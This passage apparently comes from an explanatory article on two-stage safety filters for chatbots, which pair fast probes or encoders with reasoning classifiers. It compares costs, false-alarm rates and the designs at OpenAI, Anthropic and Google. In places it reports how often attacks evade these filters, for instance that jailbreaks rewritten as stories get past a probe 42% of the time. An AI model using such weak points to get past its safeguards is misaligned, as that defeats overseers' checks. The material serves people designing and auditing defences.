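The cost ratio of 1 to 100 is close to Na's estimate for a small encoder and a reasoning filter. The ratio is much smaller when one model classifies items both with and without reasoning. On eight GPUs, Sreedhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.019 seconds per item without reasoning. Full reasoning increased this by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one sentence of reasoning increased it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds.

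If a filter of this kind answered every message directly and then reasoned about 5.1% of them, the average time per message would rise by only about 14%, to 0.022 seconds. But a single user can wait several seconds for a long chain of thought. In a cascade, the only people who wait are those whose messages looked suspicious, and most of them did nothing wrong.

OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict and the system can still intervene if it finds a problem. This works better for content that causes harm gradually, such as spam, than for a harmful recipe that the user can copy immediately.

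Fast classifiers can instead check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na's label-only filter read harmful answers one sentence at a time and stopped 95% of them, usually early, because most revealed their harmful content in the first sentence or two. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If every check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of 20 sentences would be stopped 18% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the threshold still has to be set according to the false-alarm rate for whole answers.

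### How companies divide the work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described two-stage designs, and only OpenAI's clearly depends on a reasoning model.

| Company | First stage | Share passed on | Second stage | Published false alarm figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Small classifiers that detect a topic | None given | Safety Reasoner | None given |
| Anthropic | Linear probe | 5.5% | Trained classifier, averaged with the probe | 0.05% of all queries refused |
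| Google | Probe | About 8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% of ordinary requests for the probe alone, 0.3% for Flash alone |

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers that decide only whether content is about the subject. Safety Reasoner then classifies what they flag using a detailed list of categories. A student's question about cell division and a request for help with a pathogen could both reach this second stage. The reasoning model isn't overruling the classifier, because the classifier doesn't decide whether content is harmful. But the reasoning model must be very accurate on harmless biology questions, and without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether it is.

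*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which checked inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and used 23.7% more compute. The later system refused 0.05% of all queries, some of them presumably harmful, so its false positive rate can't be much above that.

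The improvement is smaller than it appears from those two headline figures. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, a version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, and an intermediate two-stage system refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system.

The larger gain is in compute. The intermediate system screened everything with a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage, and sent on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with more than three quarters used for screening. A probe uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% passed on, the average falls to about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Once few messages reach the second stage, an operator saves more compute by making the first stage more efficient than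 by shortening the chain of thought.

Combining the probe with a small classifier also improved detection. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the pair did better than either filter alone and better than two ordinary classifiers combined. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second ordinary classifier to catch attacks the first one missed. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, which somewhat inflates the results for every combination. Human testers later spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system and found one serious weakness. They had found five in the intermediate system, but with almost three times as many attempts, so these results don't show that the rates differ.

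Google's design gives the language model more power to overrule the probe, but only in uncertain cases. The probe passes messages with very low scores and blocks those with very high ones. Gemini decides the rest and can change the outcome in either direction. In tests on cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues found that the pair had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

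The two filters fail on different messages, which helps explain the gain. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 9% of the known jailbreaks and 21% of the stories. The probe wrongly flagged 7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and Flash wrongly flagged 14%.

Sending more messages to the language model helped only up to a point, after which the error rose again. This is the most direct support in moderation for the sixth prediction, because it means the probe's confident verdicts were better left alone. But the margins of error were wide, and the error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a different weighting could move the point where the error starts to rise. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to the smallest reasoning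 allowance that Google's interface permits, gave worse results than pairing it with Flash. Nobody has published the same error curve for a model that reasons at length. Kramár and colleagues don't say that the version Google deployed includes the second stage.

### Which messages to send on

The usual rule is to send messages that score near the threshold to a second filter. Na's label-only filter was wrong on 17.2% of all cases but only 5.5% of the half it was most certain about, so it must have been wrong on about 28.9% of the other half. A second filter would improve the result only if its error rate on that other half were lower.

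Operators may have to send much of their traffic to the larger model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter encoder with the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard. With the certainty threshold at 0.95, the encoder passed on 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, and the pair's F1 was 77.4 on prompts and 65.0 on responses. At 0.99, it passed on 62% and 58%, and F1 rose to 81.1 and 70.2. The cascade saved computation, but its scores fell between those of the two models used alone.

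The rule also depends on the first filter giving lower confidence scores when it is likely to be wrong. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by comparing two cascades that sent on the same number of items. One sent on the items with the lowest confidence scores and the other chose items at random, and they performed about equally well. The first model, which judged chatbot answers, had low confidence so often that the cascade sent on at least 92% of items in every test. An operator can run the same comparison on a few hundred labelled messages before relying on a confidence score.

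Even a good signal may save money without improving accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cascades in which a fast judge called Jev ran before one of various language models. When the second judge was the best language model, the cascade's accuracy was between 2.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher than that model's alone. On six of the test sets, the cascade cost 16% to 48% as much as the model alone and lost 0.2 to 1.8 points. According to the paper's title, the two kinds of judge are "wrong in the same places", which would explain why a second opinion rarely helped.

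Another rule is to send a message to the reasoning model when two filters classify it differently. This saves no compute if the reasoning model is one of the two filters, because it has already run. Instead, a probe and an encoder, which need little compute, could both check every message, and the reasoning model would decide only the messages they classify differently. The language model did best in this role on plant diseases. However, if the probe and the encoder make the same error, the message never reaches the reasoning model.

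An operator could also run one filter several times and check whether its answers disagree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that this multiplies the cost of the first stage by the number of runs. It also cites evidence that agreement is a poor signal when answers are short, which would include one-word verdicts.

A third approach is to look for difficult content. *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) tested whether people and reasoning models find the same cases hard. Each of 1,854 American adults saw up to 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a written policy. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 judged the same pairs, 29,664 in all.

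People tended to take longer to decide when a model wrote more reasoning. A one standard deviation increase in a model's reasoning tokens went with just over one extra second of human time, compared with a median decision time of 11.2 seconds. When both posts in a pair used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models' token counts rose by more than one standard deviation.

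Davidson suggests that long reasoning could flag cases for human review. But the experiment measured effort and had no correct answers, so it could not test whether longer reasoning goes with wrong verdicts. The length is also known only after the reasoning model has run, so it can help decide whether to call in a person but not whether to run the model. A much simpler rule based on the text, such as checking whether two posts use the same slur, might work as well. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* raises this problem for the whole field, because studies of cascades rarely check whether a signal provides more information than the text of the question.

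An operator can also decide when to use reasoning by policy instead of by message. Sreedhar and colleagues recommend direct answers while the rules stay the same, and reasoning when rules are new or altered. Their dual-mode Llama filter scored 86.5 with reasoning and 83.2 without on CoSA's policies for special settings, a gap that was absent on standard benchmarks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also advises against calling the model on every event and suggests keeping it for ambiguous cases that need the policy.

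### Checking the overrides

An operator can't tell from complaints whether the overrides help, whichever rule it uses. Users whose harmless messages are blocked may appeal, but people who get a harmful answer past the filter have no reason to report it. The bail study had a similar gap, because its data included misconduct only by defendants whom a judge had released.

Moderators can estimate the rescue rate by labelling a random sample of overrides without seeing which filter gave which label. With 200 labelled cases and a rescue rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the rate from 50%. They need separate samples for messages the reasoning model cleared and messages it newly flagged, because the model may be reliable in only one direction. In a cascade, they also need to compare the cleared messages with a random sample of everything the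 first stage flagged.

Harmful messages that the first stage passed are harder to find. If 50 in every million passed messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Moderators can instead send known attacks through the whole system, or run the reasoning model on a random share of passed messages and check the ones it flags. The second method finds only the harmful messages that the reasoning model can recognise.
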